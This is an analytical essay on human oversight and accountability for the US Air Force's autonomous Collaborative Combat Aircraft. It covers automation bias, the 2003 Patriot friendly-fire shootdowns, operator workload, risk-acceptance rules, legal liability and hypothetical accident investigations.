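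Engineers usually test a layer with correct inputs, or assume that another layer will catch its mistakes. They therefore learn little about what happens when the inputs are wrong and the other layer has the same wrong information.

### When the operator and the software share a picture

A human check works best when the operator has information that the software lacks. Suppose the software misidentifies 2 per cent of tracks, and the operator catches 90 per cent of those errors by asking a ground controller which friendly aircraft are overdue. The share of tracks that get past both with the wrong identity is

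0.02 × (1 − 0.90) = 0.002, or 0.2 per cent

Now suppose the operator sees only the fused picture, the same combination of sensor data that the software used. With less reason to doubt the label, the operator catches 30 per cent of the errors, and the share rises to

0.02 × (1 − 0.30) = 0.014, or 1.4 per cent

That is seven times as many, although the software is no worse and the operator may be just as careful. In both cases, the Air Force could truthfully say that a human approves every shot. The figures are invented.

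Adding a second person who looks at the same display helps less than it seems. Even if that person caught 30 per cent of the errors the first one missed, almost 1 per cent of tracks would still get through with an error. The second person would probably catch fewer, because people looking at the same display often miss the same errors.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down a British Tornado on 22 March 2003 and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three people in all. Patriot's software classifies the objects its radar tracks, and a crew in a van supervises the software.

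Much of the Patriot system worked as specified when it destroyed the Tornado, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). The Tornado followed the published speeds and heights for returning to base. When it began its descent, its flight path matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radars. The criteria were very broad because they covered missiles available worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have. The crew checked for an identification signal, received none and fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

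The identification signal should have prevented this. Ground staff had checked the Tornado's encrypted transponder before the engines started, but it probably lost power later without warning the aircrew. The battery could have asked for an unencrypted reply, but it had not loaded the codes. Its communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so it reached its headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio and lacked the wider air picture. The British board also found that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the battery's crew had waited, because the aircraft's path was changing.

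It is unclear how long the crew could have waited. The British board put the time available at about a minute, but the US Army Research Laboratory report *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds. The two may have measured different intervals.

In the F/A-18 case, one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which recorded the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery made the same mistake. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the agreement made the operators "increasingly confident", and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Agreement between three sites is strong evidence only if their errors are independent. But both batteries used the same type of system, and Hawley reports that operational tests had already shown its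 software could misclassify tracks.

The number of friendly aircraft made such errors much more likely. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted 41,000 coalition sorties and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles in 30 days. If the software had recognised all nine missiles and mislabelled one sortie in 1,000, it would have produced 41 false alarms, and 82 per cent of its "hostile" labels would have been wrong. The board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for this war. A CCA looking for a few enemy fighters among hundreds of friendly aircraft would face the same problem.

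People in cockpits and on ships make these mistakes too. In December 2024 a US Navy ship shot down a Navy F/A-18, an error that *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) links to rushed training and failed equipment. In March 2026 Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that unnamed sources suspected at least one crewed Kuwaiti fighter was involved. A fair assessment therefore compares a CCA's error rate with that of crewed forces rather than with zero.

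### Why operators stop checking

Automation bias is excessive reliance on an automated system. People may miss a problem because the system raised no alarm, or follow its advice when other evidence contradicts it.

In a 1999 experiment, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both errors by giving students a simulated flying task. Some students had a computer aid that was usually right, while others had only the instruments. When the aid failed to report an event, the students who had it responded correctly about 59 per cent of the time, compared with about 97 per cent for those without it. When the aid gave wrong advice, the students who had it followed the advice in roughly two-thirds of cases, even though reliable instruments contradicted it. The same group later found that two-person crews were about as prone to automation bias as people working alone.

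The experiments used students in a simple simulator, so the exact rate probably differs for fighter pilots. But they show that adding a good aid can make people worse at catching the errors that remain. Designers therefore cannot assume that operators will catch the same share of errors with the aid as they did in tests without it.

Training can make automation bias worse. Hawley writes that Patriot's culture encouraged crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had also weakened officers' ability to keep track of other aircraft.

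According to Hawley, the Army assumed that operators would make up for known faults in Patriot's classification software, but never tested this. Testers treated soldiers' performance as a support matter, separate from the system's performance. The software team could therefore count on crews to catch errors, and trainers could complete their courses, without anyone having to show how many errors the crews caught. When the Army later tested software meant to fix the problems, conditions that could lead to friendly fire were still far too common.

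### A better look that leaves less time

Mission autonomy can also weaken the operator's check by using up the time the operator needs for it. In the intercept, a shot at Track 7 is possible for 90 seconds. Suppose designers reward the software for being certain, so it spends the first 78 seconds flying closer for a better sensor view. This cuts its error rate from 2 per cent to 1 per cent but leaves the operator 12 seconds to decide.

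In twelve seconds, the operator can read the tablet but cannot call the ground controller. If the operator then catches only 30 per cent of the software's errors instead of 90 per cent, the share of tracks that get past both the software and the operator rises from 0.2 to 0.7 per cent. A test of the software alone would show its error rate falling from 2 to 1 per cent, although the whole system would make three and a half times as many errors.

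The aircraft may not fire without an answer from the operator, so an operator who runs out of time can let the opportunity pass. Doing so is harder when the display is counting down and the track may be about to attack a friendly crew. Designers can reduce the pressure by having the software send its first, uncertain identification as an early warning and then update it. They can also have the software's filter reject any plan that leaves the operator less than, say, 30 seconds to decide, though the aircraft would then miss some chances to fire.

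### One pilot and several aircraft

An operator with several aircraft has even less time for each decision. If five CCAs detect the same raid and each sends a request at once, a pilot who needs 20 seconds per request will take 100 seconds to answer them all. If requests expire after 90 seconds, the fifth will expire before the pilot finishes it. The average request rate hides this problem because requests tend to arrive together.

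The average load can be too high as well. Suppose flying the crewed fighter takes 30 per cent of the pilot's attention, and each CCA needs 15 seconds of attention every two minutes, or 12.5 per cent. With three CCAs, the pilot is busy 67.5 per cent of the time. With eight, the tasks would take 130 per cent of the time available, so the pilot would have to skip or rush some.

In a 2007 study of a similar task, Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain had 42 US Navy personnel supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight and redirect them to new targets. Performance and awareness of the situation fell significantly with 16 missiles, and the results suggested that performance drops once an operator is busy more than about 70 per cent of the time. The study does not show that a fighter pilot could manage 12 CCAs, because the participants sat at a desk with no aircraft to fly, and a missile that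 needs only a new target is simpler to supervise than a CCA. The 70 per cent threshold is still a useful starting point for tests.

The Air Force has not decided how many CCAs one person will command. Past proposals have ranged from three to eight per crewed fighter (Trevithick, 2026, *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones*). At a military simulation conference on 1 December 2026, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior acquisition officer, said a "massive cognitive load" was already overwhelming operators in general and warned that "we risk drowning people in the data" once the Air Force connects everything.

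Lieutenant Colonel Jensen told the Air & Space Forces Association panel in February that the mental burden of managing other aircraft was "quite high", but he expected it to fall as the autonomy improved. Cropsey wants the decision to be largely intuitive, much like using a smartphone.

A simpler display takes less of the operator's attention, but it can leave them with only the software's conclusion. The operator might then have time to check all eight aircraft but no independent evidence to check them against. A better compromise would keep the display simple and reserve a place for one piece of evidence from outside the fused picture, such as a controller's list of overdue friendly aircraft.

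### An override after the permission

A run-time monitor can disrupt a shot that was acceptable a few seconds earlier. Suppose the operator has given the 60-second permission to fire at Track 7 west of the boundary line. Track 7 is now 12 kilometres west of the line and has turned back towards it. It will fly 10 kilometres during the missile's 40-second flight, so the missile should hit it 2 kilometres west of the line. The weapons computer checks this and approves the launch.

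Just before launch, the monitor detects another aircraft on a collision course and turns the CCA away. The manoeuvre and the return to a firing position take 12 seconds, during which Track 7 flies another 3 kilometres. When the CCA launches, Track 7 is still 9 kilometres west of the line and the permission has not expired. But the missile still takes 40 seconds to arrive, so it hits Track 7 a kilometre east of the line.

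Flight control correctly avoided the collision, and the aircraft acted within the operator's permission as worded. The mistake was using a calculation made before the manoeuvre. The turn could also have put a friendly fighter in front of the missile's radar, which a check of time and position alone would not detect.

One remedy is to have any override suspend the permission until the weapons computer has repeated all its checks. The monitor then needs a one-way connection to the weapons equipment, so it can stop a launch but not start one. False alarms from the monitor would also block valid launches, so its designers and the weapons engineers have to agree on how many are acceptable.

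### An update that changes the requests

A mission software update can weaken the human check without changing anyone's authority. Suppose the old version makes 20 requests for permission to attack in a series of missions, one of which (5 per cent) names the wrong kind of target. An operator who catches 90 per cent of such errors approves an average of 0.1 bad requests. Pilots complain that the software is too cautious, so the supplier lowers the confidence threshold for making a request. The new version makes 60 requests in the same missions, six of which (10 per cent) are wrong. If the busier operator catches only 70 per cent of these, an average of 1.8 get through, 18 times as many as before.

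An update can also change the grounds for a request without changing the display. The old version might have labelled a track hostile only after detecting a type of radar the enemy uses, while the new one also does so for a suspicious flight path. An operator who trained on the old version would trust the label too much. Brigadier General Epperson told the February panel that the Air Force was still learning how to train crews to adapt when the autonomy changes.

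The airworthiness engineers would have no reason to object to this update, because the aircraft would manoeuvre as before. The software might also pass a regression test that checked only whether every request was within the rules. Hawley reports that Army evaluators found a related problem with Patriot, whose upgraded software demanded more of operators than the Army's training standard provided. The Air Force therefore needs to test how operators handle some updates, as well as testing the software, particularly when an update changes the number of requests or the evidence behind them.

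### Looking for unsafe interactions

Engineers can use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson developed, to look for accidents of this kind. Traditional fault analysis mostly covers which parts might break, while STPA also covers how parts that work as designed could together cause harm.

Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, such as the death of a friendly crew, and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a control structure, a diagram of who gives commands to whom and what information comes back. In the intercept, the operator commands the mission software, which commands flight control, and the tablet shows the operator the results. For each command, analysts ask whether it could be unsafe to give it, withhold it, give it at the wrong time, or end it too soon or too late. Finally, they work out what could cause each unsafe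 case, including a person's false belief or incorrect information in a program.

The table applies these questions to one command, the operator's permission to fire at Track 7.

| How the command could be unsafe | Example | Possible cause | Safety requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator does not give it | Track 7 is hostile and attacks a friendly crew | Four other requests are ahead of it on the tablet | Rank requests by urgency and time left |
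| The operator gives it | Track 7 is friendly | The software and the tablet use the same wrong label | Show evidence from outside the fused picture |
| The operator gives it too late | The missile hits Track 7 east of the line | The software delayed its request to get a better view | Refuse a launch that cannot finish within the limits |
| It stays in force too long | The aircraft fires after a collision warning has changed its position | Nothing tells the weapons computer about the override | Suspend permission until the computer repeats its checks |

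In the second row, a component analysis might show only that the tablet accurately displays the label it receives. An STPA analyst would ask why the operator believes that Track 7 is hostile, trace the belief to the fused picture, and find that the software's request comes from that picture too. The analyst can then write a requirement for separate evidence before anyone has built the display, when it is easy to add.

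The control structure can also include the people who develop and approve the software. Analysts can then treat "release the update" as another command, one that is unsafe if nobody has retrained the operators. This wider view fits the historical evidence. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the Patriot shootdowns and the USS Vincennes' 1988 destruction of an Iranian airliner to argue that flaws in buying and developing software contribute to military accidents.

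STPA can identify a shared picture as dangerous, but it does not produce a probability, so it cannot show whether operators catch 30 or 90 per cent of the errors. Its results also depend on the diagram the analysts draw. If they leave out the ground controller, they may never notice that an update has left no time to call one. A large system can have hundreds of unsafe commands, so analysts have to decide which to work through first.

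### What separation still achieves, and what to test

Supporters of separate layers can reply that these faults do not justify merging them. A wrong label cannot by itself crash the aircraft, and a bad tactical update cannot fire a missile if the release equipment is truly independent of the mission software. An integrated program would mislabel Track 7 too, and it might have fewer barriers between that error and a missile launch.

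Separating the layers can also make a fault easier to trace. If the aircraft records every message between the layers, investigators can see which track the software used, when it requested permission, what the operator saw and whether a monitor intervened. The Defense Science Board often lacked enough data to establish the exact causes of the Patriot failures. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Human-AI mission debrief enters Air Force through ARCADE* describes a debriefing tool for Jensen's unit. The tool will be most useful if the recordings include the operator's display as well as the aircraft's data.

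This reply is right about the design but does not supply the missing evidence. Records help prevent later accidents, and barriers between programs do not stop false information from reaching both the software and the operator.

The most important missing figure is the share of the software's errors that operators catch. Testers could measure it by inserting false labels into realistic missions without warning the operators. During the test, the operators would need to command the planned number of CCAs while flying their own aircraft. If they caught 90 of 100 false labels, the true catch rate would probably be between about 82 and 95 per cent. With a software error rate of 2 per cent, the software would then mislabel between 0.1 and 0.36 per cent of tracks without the operators noticing.

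The false labels have to resemble the software's real errors. If testers insert obvious ones, such as a "fighter" label on a track moving at the speed of an airliner, operators will catch too many and the result will look better than it should. The real errors are likely to involve ambiguous tracks, which are the hardest for people to recognise.

Testing the whole system avoids that problem but takes much longer. By the 3/n rule, testers would need about 1,500 independent encounters without an error to show that the software and operator together misidentify fewer than 0.2 per cent of friendly tracks. They could run most of these in a simulator with real operators, then check a smaller number in flight. Some runs should combine problems from different layers, for example by triggering a collision warning just after a permission or cutting the link while several requests are waiting.

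Test pilots who have spent months with the software will probably catch more errors than an ordinary squadron in its first week of war, so testers need crews with the training the Air Force intends to give everyone. They also need to repeat at least part of the test whenever an update changes what those crews have to decide.

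## Who answers for each layer

If tests show that operators miss three in ten of the software's identification errors, someone has to decide whether the aircraft may fly with that weakness. If a missile later hits a friendly aircraft, other people will decide what went wrong, whether to punish anyone and who compensates the families.

| Kind of responsibility | Question | Who decides in the United States | Possible result |
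|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering approval | Was the aircraft safe enough to fly in this configuration? | Engineers and acquisition officials | A flight limit or a redesign |
| Military command | Were the orders, training and supervision adequate? | The chain of command | Retraining, or removal from a post |
| Criminal liability | Did a particular person commit an offence? | A court-martial or another criminal court | Punishment |
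| Compensation | Who pays for the harm? | The government or a civil court | Payment, sometimes without any finding of fault |

Many people can contribute to a fatal accident without a court finding any of them guilty of a crime. In April 1994 two US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. The fighter pilots misidentified the helicopters, the crew of a radar aircraft did not warn them, and the helicopters were using the wrong identification code for the area. Only one person, an officer aboard the radar aircraft, faced a court-martial, which acquitted him.

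### Duties before, during and after a flight

The table shows a reasonable division of duties for a CCA. It is based on published rules and ordinary engineering practice because the contracts are not public.

| Party | Before the flight | During the flight | After an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft maker | Designs flight control and supplies evidence that it is safe | Monitors data on some test flights | Analyses the data and corrects the design |
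| Mission autonomy supplier | Tests the tactics and states the software's limits | Monitors data on some test flights | Explains the software's choices and corrects them |
| Integrator | Connects the two kinds of software and tests them together | Monitors data on some test flights | Finds out whether the fault lay in one product or in the connection |
| Government owner of A-GRA, the interface standard | Defines the messages and checks that suppliers comply | None | Corrects the standard if it allowed the fault |
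| Airworthiness authority | Approves the level of risk for a stated configuration | None | Reviews or withdraws the approval |
| Weapons safety board | Reviews the path from permission to launch | None | Reviews that path again |
| Test organisation | Sets the limits and stopping rules for each test | Runs the test and stops it if necessary | Preserves the results |
| Commander | Sets the rules, assigns the aircraft and makes sure crews have trained | Supervises and can withdraw authority | Orders an inquiry and considers discipline |
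| Operator | Learns the software's limits | Commands the aircraft and authorises shots | Reports what happened |

One organisation can have several of these duties. The test organisation also varies. The U.S. Air Force lists July's missile launch under its Air Dominance Combined Test Force, while the Experimental Operations Unit has flown its own sorties. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the people who flew the YFQ-44A in that unit's April exercise were neither engineers nor test pilots. Someone would have needed to decide beforehand whether the unit, the programme office or the company could stop the flying if an operator found a fault.

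### Where the June 2026 contracts leave a gap

In June 2026 the U.S. Air Force bought the aircraft and their mission software separately. The aircraft contracts cover the first three production lots, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. For the software, the Air Force set up a pool of six companies and paid three of them, Anduril, Collins and Shield AI, for six months of work. It plans to keep one or two for another six months and choose a main supplier by summer 2027. It can also buy licences from any of the six companies over six years.

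Mobility Engineering Technology reports, citing a 2024 Air Force presentation, that the aircraft makers are responsible for integrating the separately bought mission and flight software. The Air Force therefore has one company to contact when the two don't work together.

The aircraft maker neither writes nor chooses the mission software, and A-GRA lets the software supplier keep its tactics private. After an accident, the maker could say that the software was faulty, the supplier could say that it met the standard, and both could be right. It is not publicly known which of them guarantees the aircraft and software together.

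Anduril's position is especially awkward because it builds aircraft and also sells mission software. Prus reports in *U.S. Air Force selects Anduril Lattice mission autonomy software* that separate teams do the two jobs. Still, Anduril has to integrate Shield AI's Hivemind into its aircraft while competing with Shield AI to become the main supplier. There is no public evidence that Anduril has treated its rival unfairly, but if one of its aircraft crashed with Hivemind aboard, Anduril's engineers would have to judge whether the fault was theirs or Shield AI's.

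The Air Force will pay the full licence fee only if the software provides a combat capability that matches operators' needs and feedback. This gives suppliers a good reason to fix whatever annoys pilots, but less reason to fix errors that pilots don't notice, such as a wrong label that they accept.

Two aircraft types and three funded suppliers make six possible combinations, and the full pool of suppliers makes twelve, not counting software versions. The government chooses the combination, so it should answer for approving it. The U.S. Air Force's *Airworthiness Risk Assessment and Acceptance* (2020), an airworthiness bulletin, already makes each programme's chief engineer responsible for carrying out technical risk management. The Air Force could close most of the gap in accountability by requiring that engineer to sign for every pairing of flight software and mission software that flies.

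### Who may accept a risk

Under MIL-STD-882E, engineers rate the risk from each hazard as high, serious, medium or low. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020) requires a designated official to accept each risk before anyone exposes people or equipment to the hazard. The programme manager accepts low and medium risks. An official at the level of program executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes, accepts serious risks, and the service's top acquisition official accepts high risks.

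For a catastrophic hazard, such as one that could kill someone or destroy a CCA, the Air Force's thresholds work out as follows.

| Chance per flight hour | Risk level | Who accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 or more | High | The service's acquisition executive |
| From 1 in a million up to 1 in 100,000 | Serious | An official at program executive officer level |
| Less than 1 in a million | Medium | The programme manager |

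In 2024 the head of the office that Colonel Helfrich now leads held the title of program executive officer, according to CSIS's *The Department of Defense's Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*, so serious CCA risks probably go to someone at Helfrich's level. A representative of the aircraft's users must also formally agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk.

In the Air Force, a technical airworthiness authority or a delegate approves the estimates of a risk's severity and probability, and a different official decides whether to accept the risk. This separation makes it harder for an official under deadline pressure to lower the estimates as well as accept the risk.

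The unit used to measure a hazard can change who decides. Suppose a weapons fault would send one missile in 5,000 into a neighbouring crewed fighter. The bulletin measures such hazards per use of a weapon, so this is a high risk. If the aircraft launches one missile every 100 flight hours, the fault would cause one accident every 500,000 hours, and measuring by the hour would make it only a serious risk.

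Each rating also covers only one hazard. If ten unrelated hazards each destroy one aircraft every 200,000 hours, each is rated a serious risk, so none has to go to the acquisition executive. Together they destroy one aircraft every 20,000 hours, which would be rated a high risk if it had a single cause. Officials therefore need to see the total as well as the separate ratings.

Like an airworthiness finding, a risk acceptance applies only to a particular configuration and way of operating, according to NDIA slides on the policy. A software update can therefore make it obsolete, and so can an accident. Officials must accept a risk again if new data show that it is higher or lower than they thought, according to AcqNotes, a reference site on defence acquisition that reproduces the standard's text. When engineers discover a serious or high risk on an aircraft in service, the chief engineer has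 30 days to brief the technical authority on a plan, during which a supplier that updated its software every night could release 30 versions.

### Britain's duty holders

Britain puts more of the responsibility on commanders. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the aircraft's safety case had been prepared carelessly and that responsibility for airworthiness was spread too widely. The Ministry of Defence then set up the Military Aviation Authority and a system of named duty holders.

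The three levels of duty holder are the senior duty holder, who is the head of the service; the operating duty holder, a senior officer below that; and the delivery duty holder, a commander close to the flying, often a station commander. Each is personally accountable for keeping the risk to life tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. A delivery duty holder who cannot meet both conditions has to refer the risk upwards or stop the flying.

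In the US system, acquisition officials accept the risk and the users' representative agrees to it. In the British system, engineers and suppliers advise a commander, who owns the risk. This makes it easier to identify the person who should have stopped a dangerous flight. But a commander can only be as well informed as the engineers, and a station commander has no practical way to check a neural network. Naming one accountable person could also make everyone else less careful, unless the suppliers have clear duties of their own.

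The US and British systems would also treat the loss of a CCA differently. The US ratings count the aircraft's cost even if nobody is hurt. The British duty concerns risk to life, so it puts much more weight on the people below the aircraft and the crews beside it.

### Legal review of the weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war, requires states to review any new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Australia, Sweden and Britain are parties to the treaty. The United States and Turkey are not, although the Pentagon has required similar reviews under its own policy since the 1970s.

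The AIM-120 itself should be easy for lawyers to review, since crews already aim it at particular aircraft. Putting it on a CCA raises more questions. If an operator selects each target, the lawyers need to know whether the CCA will attack only that target. If software selects the targets, they also need to know how well it distinguishes a fighter from an airliner, and in what conditions. They depend on engineers for the test results needed to answer that.

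An Article 36 review covers a weapon's expected use but does not approve individual attacks, so commanders still have to apply the law to each one. States rarely publish these reviews, and the article does not require them to.

Updates are the difficult part. A new version that saves fuel should not need another legal review, but one that changes what the software labels as hostile might. Reviewers could list the facts their conclusion relied on, such as "an operator selects every target" or "fewer than one airliner in 10,000 receives a hostile label". The supplier would then have to request a new review whenever an update might make one of those statements false.

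### When a mistake becomes a crime

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a military commander can be guilty of war crimes that subordinates commit. The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court applies the doctrine to commanders who had effective control over the forces, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The United States is not a party to the statute but accepts the general doctrine.

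Command responsibility doesn't transfer easily to software. It requires a subordinate to have committed a crime, and a program can't commit one because it has no intentions. Prosecutors would have to show instead that the commander personally committed an offence, for example by sending out an aircraft knowing that it would attack civilians.

An honest mistake is usually not a war crime. The main offence of attacking civilians requires intent, which an operator who reasonably believed that an airliner was a bomber would lack. Accidentally shooting down a friendly aircraft is not normally a war crime either. US military law does punish carelessness, through offences such as dereliction of duty and negligent homicide. But a prosecutor has to show what a particular person should have done differently, which is hard when the display was wrong and the operator had little time to decide.

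### Who pays

The US Supreme Court's 1988 decision in Boyle v. United Technologies limits lawsuits against companies that make military equipment. David Boyle, a Marine helicopter co-pilot, survived the impact when his helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia, but then drowned. His father argued that the escape hatch was badly designed because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. A jury awarded him $725,000.

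The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that a company is not liable under state law for a design defect in military equipment if it can show that the government approved reasonably precise specifications, that the equipment conformed to them, and that the company warned the government of any dangers known to the company but not to the government. The majority reasoned that military design involves trade-offs between safety and combat performance, which are for the government to make. It also reasoned that if juries could hold companies liable for those choices, the companies would pass the cost back to the government.

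It is uncertain how much this would protect CCA suppliers, because the Air Force deliberately left them room to innovate. CSIS quotes Lieutenant General Richard Moore, then a senior Air Force planner, as wanting to learn what industry could do without "constraining it with a requirement". If the government specified only that the software should intercept aircraft effectively, a supplier would struggle to argue that the government had approved a precise design for choosing turns. In Trevino v. General Dynamics (1989), a federal appeals court held that a rubber stamp does not count as approval, so a supplier would have a better case if Air Force engineers had examined the design in detail and discussed changes.

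The defence matters more because service members and their families generally cannot sue the government itself for injuries connected with military service, a rule the Supreme Court established in Feres v. United States in 1950. A family would normally receive military benefits, including a $100,000 death gratuity, without having to prove fault.

Federal law also excludes claims arising from combatant activities in wartime. In 1992 a federal appeals court used this exclusion to dismiss lawsuits over the Iranian airliner that the USS Vincennes had shot down, including claims against companies that had worked on the ship's weapons system. The US government later paid $61.8 million to the Iranian victims' families without accepting legal liability. Courts have disagreed about how far the exclusion protects contractors.

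### Sparrow's argument

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow starts from the premise that a war can be fought justly only if someone can answer for the deaths it causes. He argues that autonomous weapons that choose their own attacks could leave nobody fairly responsible for a wrongful killing.

Sparrow considers who could be blamed when an autonomous weapon attacks the wrong target. Blaming the programmers may be unfair, because they may have warned that this would sometimes happen, and a system that learns can behave in ways they could neither predict nor control. Blaming the commander becomes less fair the more the weapon makes its own choices instead of following instructions. Sparrow also rejects blaming the machine, because nothing could count as punishing it. He concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

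Marcus Schulzke argues in *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013) that developers and commanders can share responsibility for what an autonomous weapon does, because their designs and orders shape its actions. This fits the way armed forces already work. But dividing responsibility among 20 people may leave each with too small a share to justify any penalty.

In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015), Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggest that a senior person could agree beforehand to take the blame. That person would then have a strong incentive to demand good tests. The proposal doesn't fully answer Sparrow, because volunteering for punishment does not make a person guilty of something they could not foresee.

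In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argue that the main question is whether a weapon distributes risk fairly, for example between soldiers and civilians, rather than who is responsible. People accept that a well-built bridge has a small chance of collapsing, and if one collapses despite proper design and maintenance, there may be nobody to blame. On this view, regulators should set a tolerable failure rate and punish those whose weapons exceed it. This is the most useful reply for engineers, but it needs reliable failure rates, and none have been published for the CCA's identification of targets.

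Sparrow's argument is weak against the permission to fire at Track 7, because a person chose that target. It would be much stronger if the operator could let the software attack any fighter in an area, because then nobody would have chosen the aircraft the missile hit.

### A crash after a flight software fault

In the first hypothetical accident, a CCA tries to launch a missile from under its left wing, but the missile stays on the rail. The flight software treats the missile as gone and miscalculates the aircraft's balance. During landing, the aircraft rolls left, comes down outside the airfield fence and kills a van driver.

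Engineers would start with the specification. If it required the software to check whether the missile had left the aircraft, and the code did not do so, the aircraft maker made the error. If the specification did not cover missiles that fail to launch, whoever wrote it and whoever approved it share the blame. The official who accepted the risk would also have to explain what evidence justified accepting it. That would be difficult with an autopilot as new as the one in the YFQ-42A that crashed in April.

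A commander would answer for flying the aircraft outside its approved limits, but not normally for a hidden fault in its code. Such a fault is unlikely to be a crime unless someone concealed it.

The driver's family are civilians, so the Feres rule does not stop them from suing the government. The government could still argue that it is immune for policy decisions, such as how much testing to buy. If the family sued the maker, the Boyle defence would be strongest where the Air Force had studied and approved the faulty specification. The defence would fail if the code departed from the specification, or if the maker had seen the fault in a simulator and not told the government.

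An investigator would need the flight software version, the sensor readings and the commands to the control surfaces. The weapons computer's messages would show whether it reported a launch or only an attempt. The important records outside the aircraft are the specification, the test results, the loading sheet and the signed risk acceptance. The U.S. Air Force's *AFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AFLCMCSUP* (2023) requires the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center to keep a database of risks accepted by its more senior officials. If no such record includes the hazard, the investigator would next ask who should have identified it.

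### A collision after a mission update

The second accident follows an overnight update to the mission software. The old version kept the aircraft at least 40 metres from others when changing position in a formation, and the new one allows 15 so that the aircraft can move faster. On this type of aircraft, information about its neighbours arrives 0.4 seconds late. At a closing speed of 50 metres a second, that puts the neighbour 20 metres from where the software expects it. The CCA hits a crewed fighter and kills the pilot.

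Suppose A-GRA allowed delays of up to half a second, but the supplier had tested its update with a 0.1-second delay, which would have caused an error of only 5 metres. Both the aircraft and the software met the standard. Flight control accepted each turn because it was safe to fly, and the collision monitor used the same late information.

Shield AI (2026) says that A-GRA lets the Air Force upgrade mission software "independent of the aircraft". Upgrading it that way was the mistake in this case, because the update was safe only on an aircraft with less delay. If the aircraft maker was responsible for integration and received the update in time to test it, the maker should have found the problem. If the Air Force released the update without asking for such a test, the official who released it bears more responsibility. The supplier should have stated how much delay its new tactic could tolerate,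 and the owner of the standard should have required the supplier to do so.

A commander who knew that the update was untested on that aircraft and still ordered close formation flying would share the responsibility. Criminal charges would require more, such as someone ignoring a clear warning. The pilot's family could not normally sue the government. The supplier might struggle to use the Boyle defence if it had chosen the 15-metre distance itself, because the government would then not have approved a precise specification for it.

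To sort this out, investigators would need the version of every program on the CCA, the test results for the update, and the name of whoever released it. They would also need every message that crossed the interface, with the times it was sent and received. They could not detect a delay of 0.4 seconds unless the clocks on both aircraft agreed to within a few hundredths of a second, so designers have to synchronize the clocks before the accident.

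### A permitted shot at the wrong aircraft

In the third accident, Track 7 is the overdue friendly aircraft, and the operator authorises the shot, which kills two people. The software had labelled the track hostile, and the operator had 12 seconds to decide while three other requests were waiting.

Inquiries are likely to start with the operator because the operator gave the permission, and they often start there when a person was directly involved. Stassis (2026), in *KC-46A boom mishap caused by operator and F-22 pilot errors, investigation finds*, reports that investigators blamed the damage to a tanker's refuelling boom mainly on the boom operator's control inputs. That can be fair when someone was moving the controls by hand, but an operator who approves a request has much less influence over what led to it.

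The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In her account, the nearest human takes the blame when an automated system they only partly controlled fails. To avoid this, an inquiry should ask whether a well-trained operator with the same display and the same 12 seconds would have refused. If most would have approved the shot, punishing this operator would not prevent a similar accident.

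Responsibility would then move to whoever set up the decision. The commander may have assigned the operator too many aircraft, or failed to make sure the operator heard about the overdue crew. The supplier may have known that its labels were unreliable in those conditions. Officials may have accepted the system without measuring how often operators catch a false label. But if the operator had ignored a controller's warning, a charge of dereliction or negligent homicide would be realistic.

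The families would receive military benefits but could not normally sue the government, and the combat exclusion might also protect the suppliers. If the dead had been civilians aboard an airliner, their government could demand compensation even if the operator had committed no crime.

The most important record is what the operator's display showed at the moment of the decision. Investigators would also need the software's confidence in the label and the original sensor data, to find out whether the evidence supported that label. The message giving permission, the rules of engagement, the requests awaiting a response and the recorded radio calls would show what the operator was allowed to do and had time to check. Training records and earlier test results would show whether anyone could have expected the mistake.

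### Who controls the records

Companies hold much of this information and may help investigate their own products, as General Atomics did after the April crash. The company's engineers understand the autopilot best, so excluding them would be foolish. But the company has a commercial interest in the findings, so investigators should be able to check its analysis against data the government holds itself.

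The debriefing tools that Anduril and others are building will not be enough for an investigation. An independent engineer would need the recorded inputs and the exact software version to rerun the decision.

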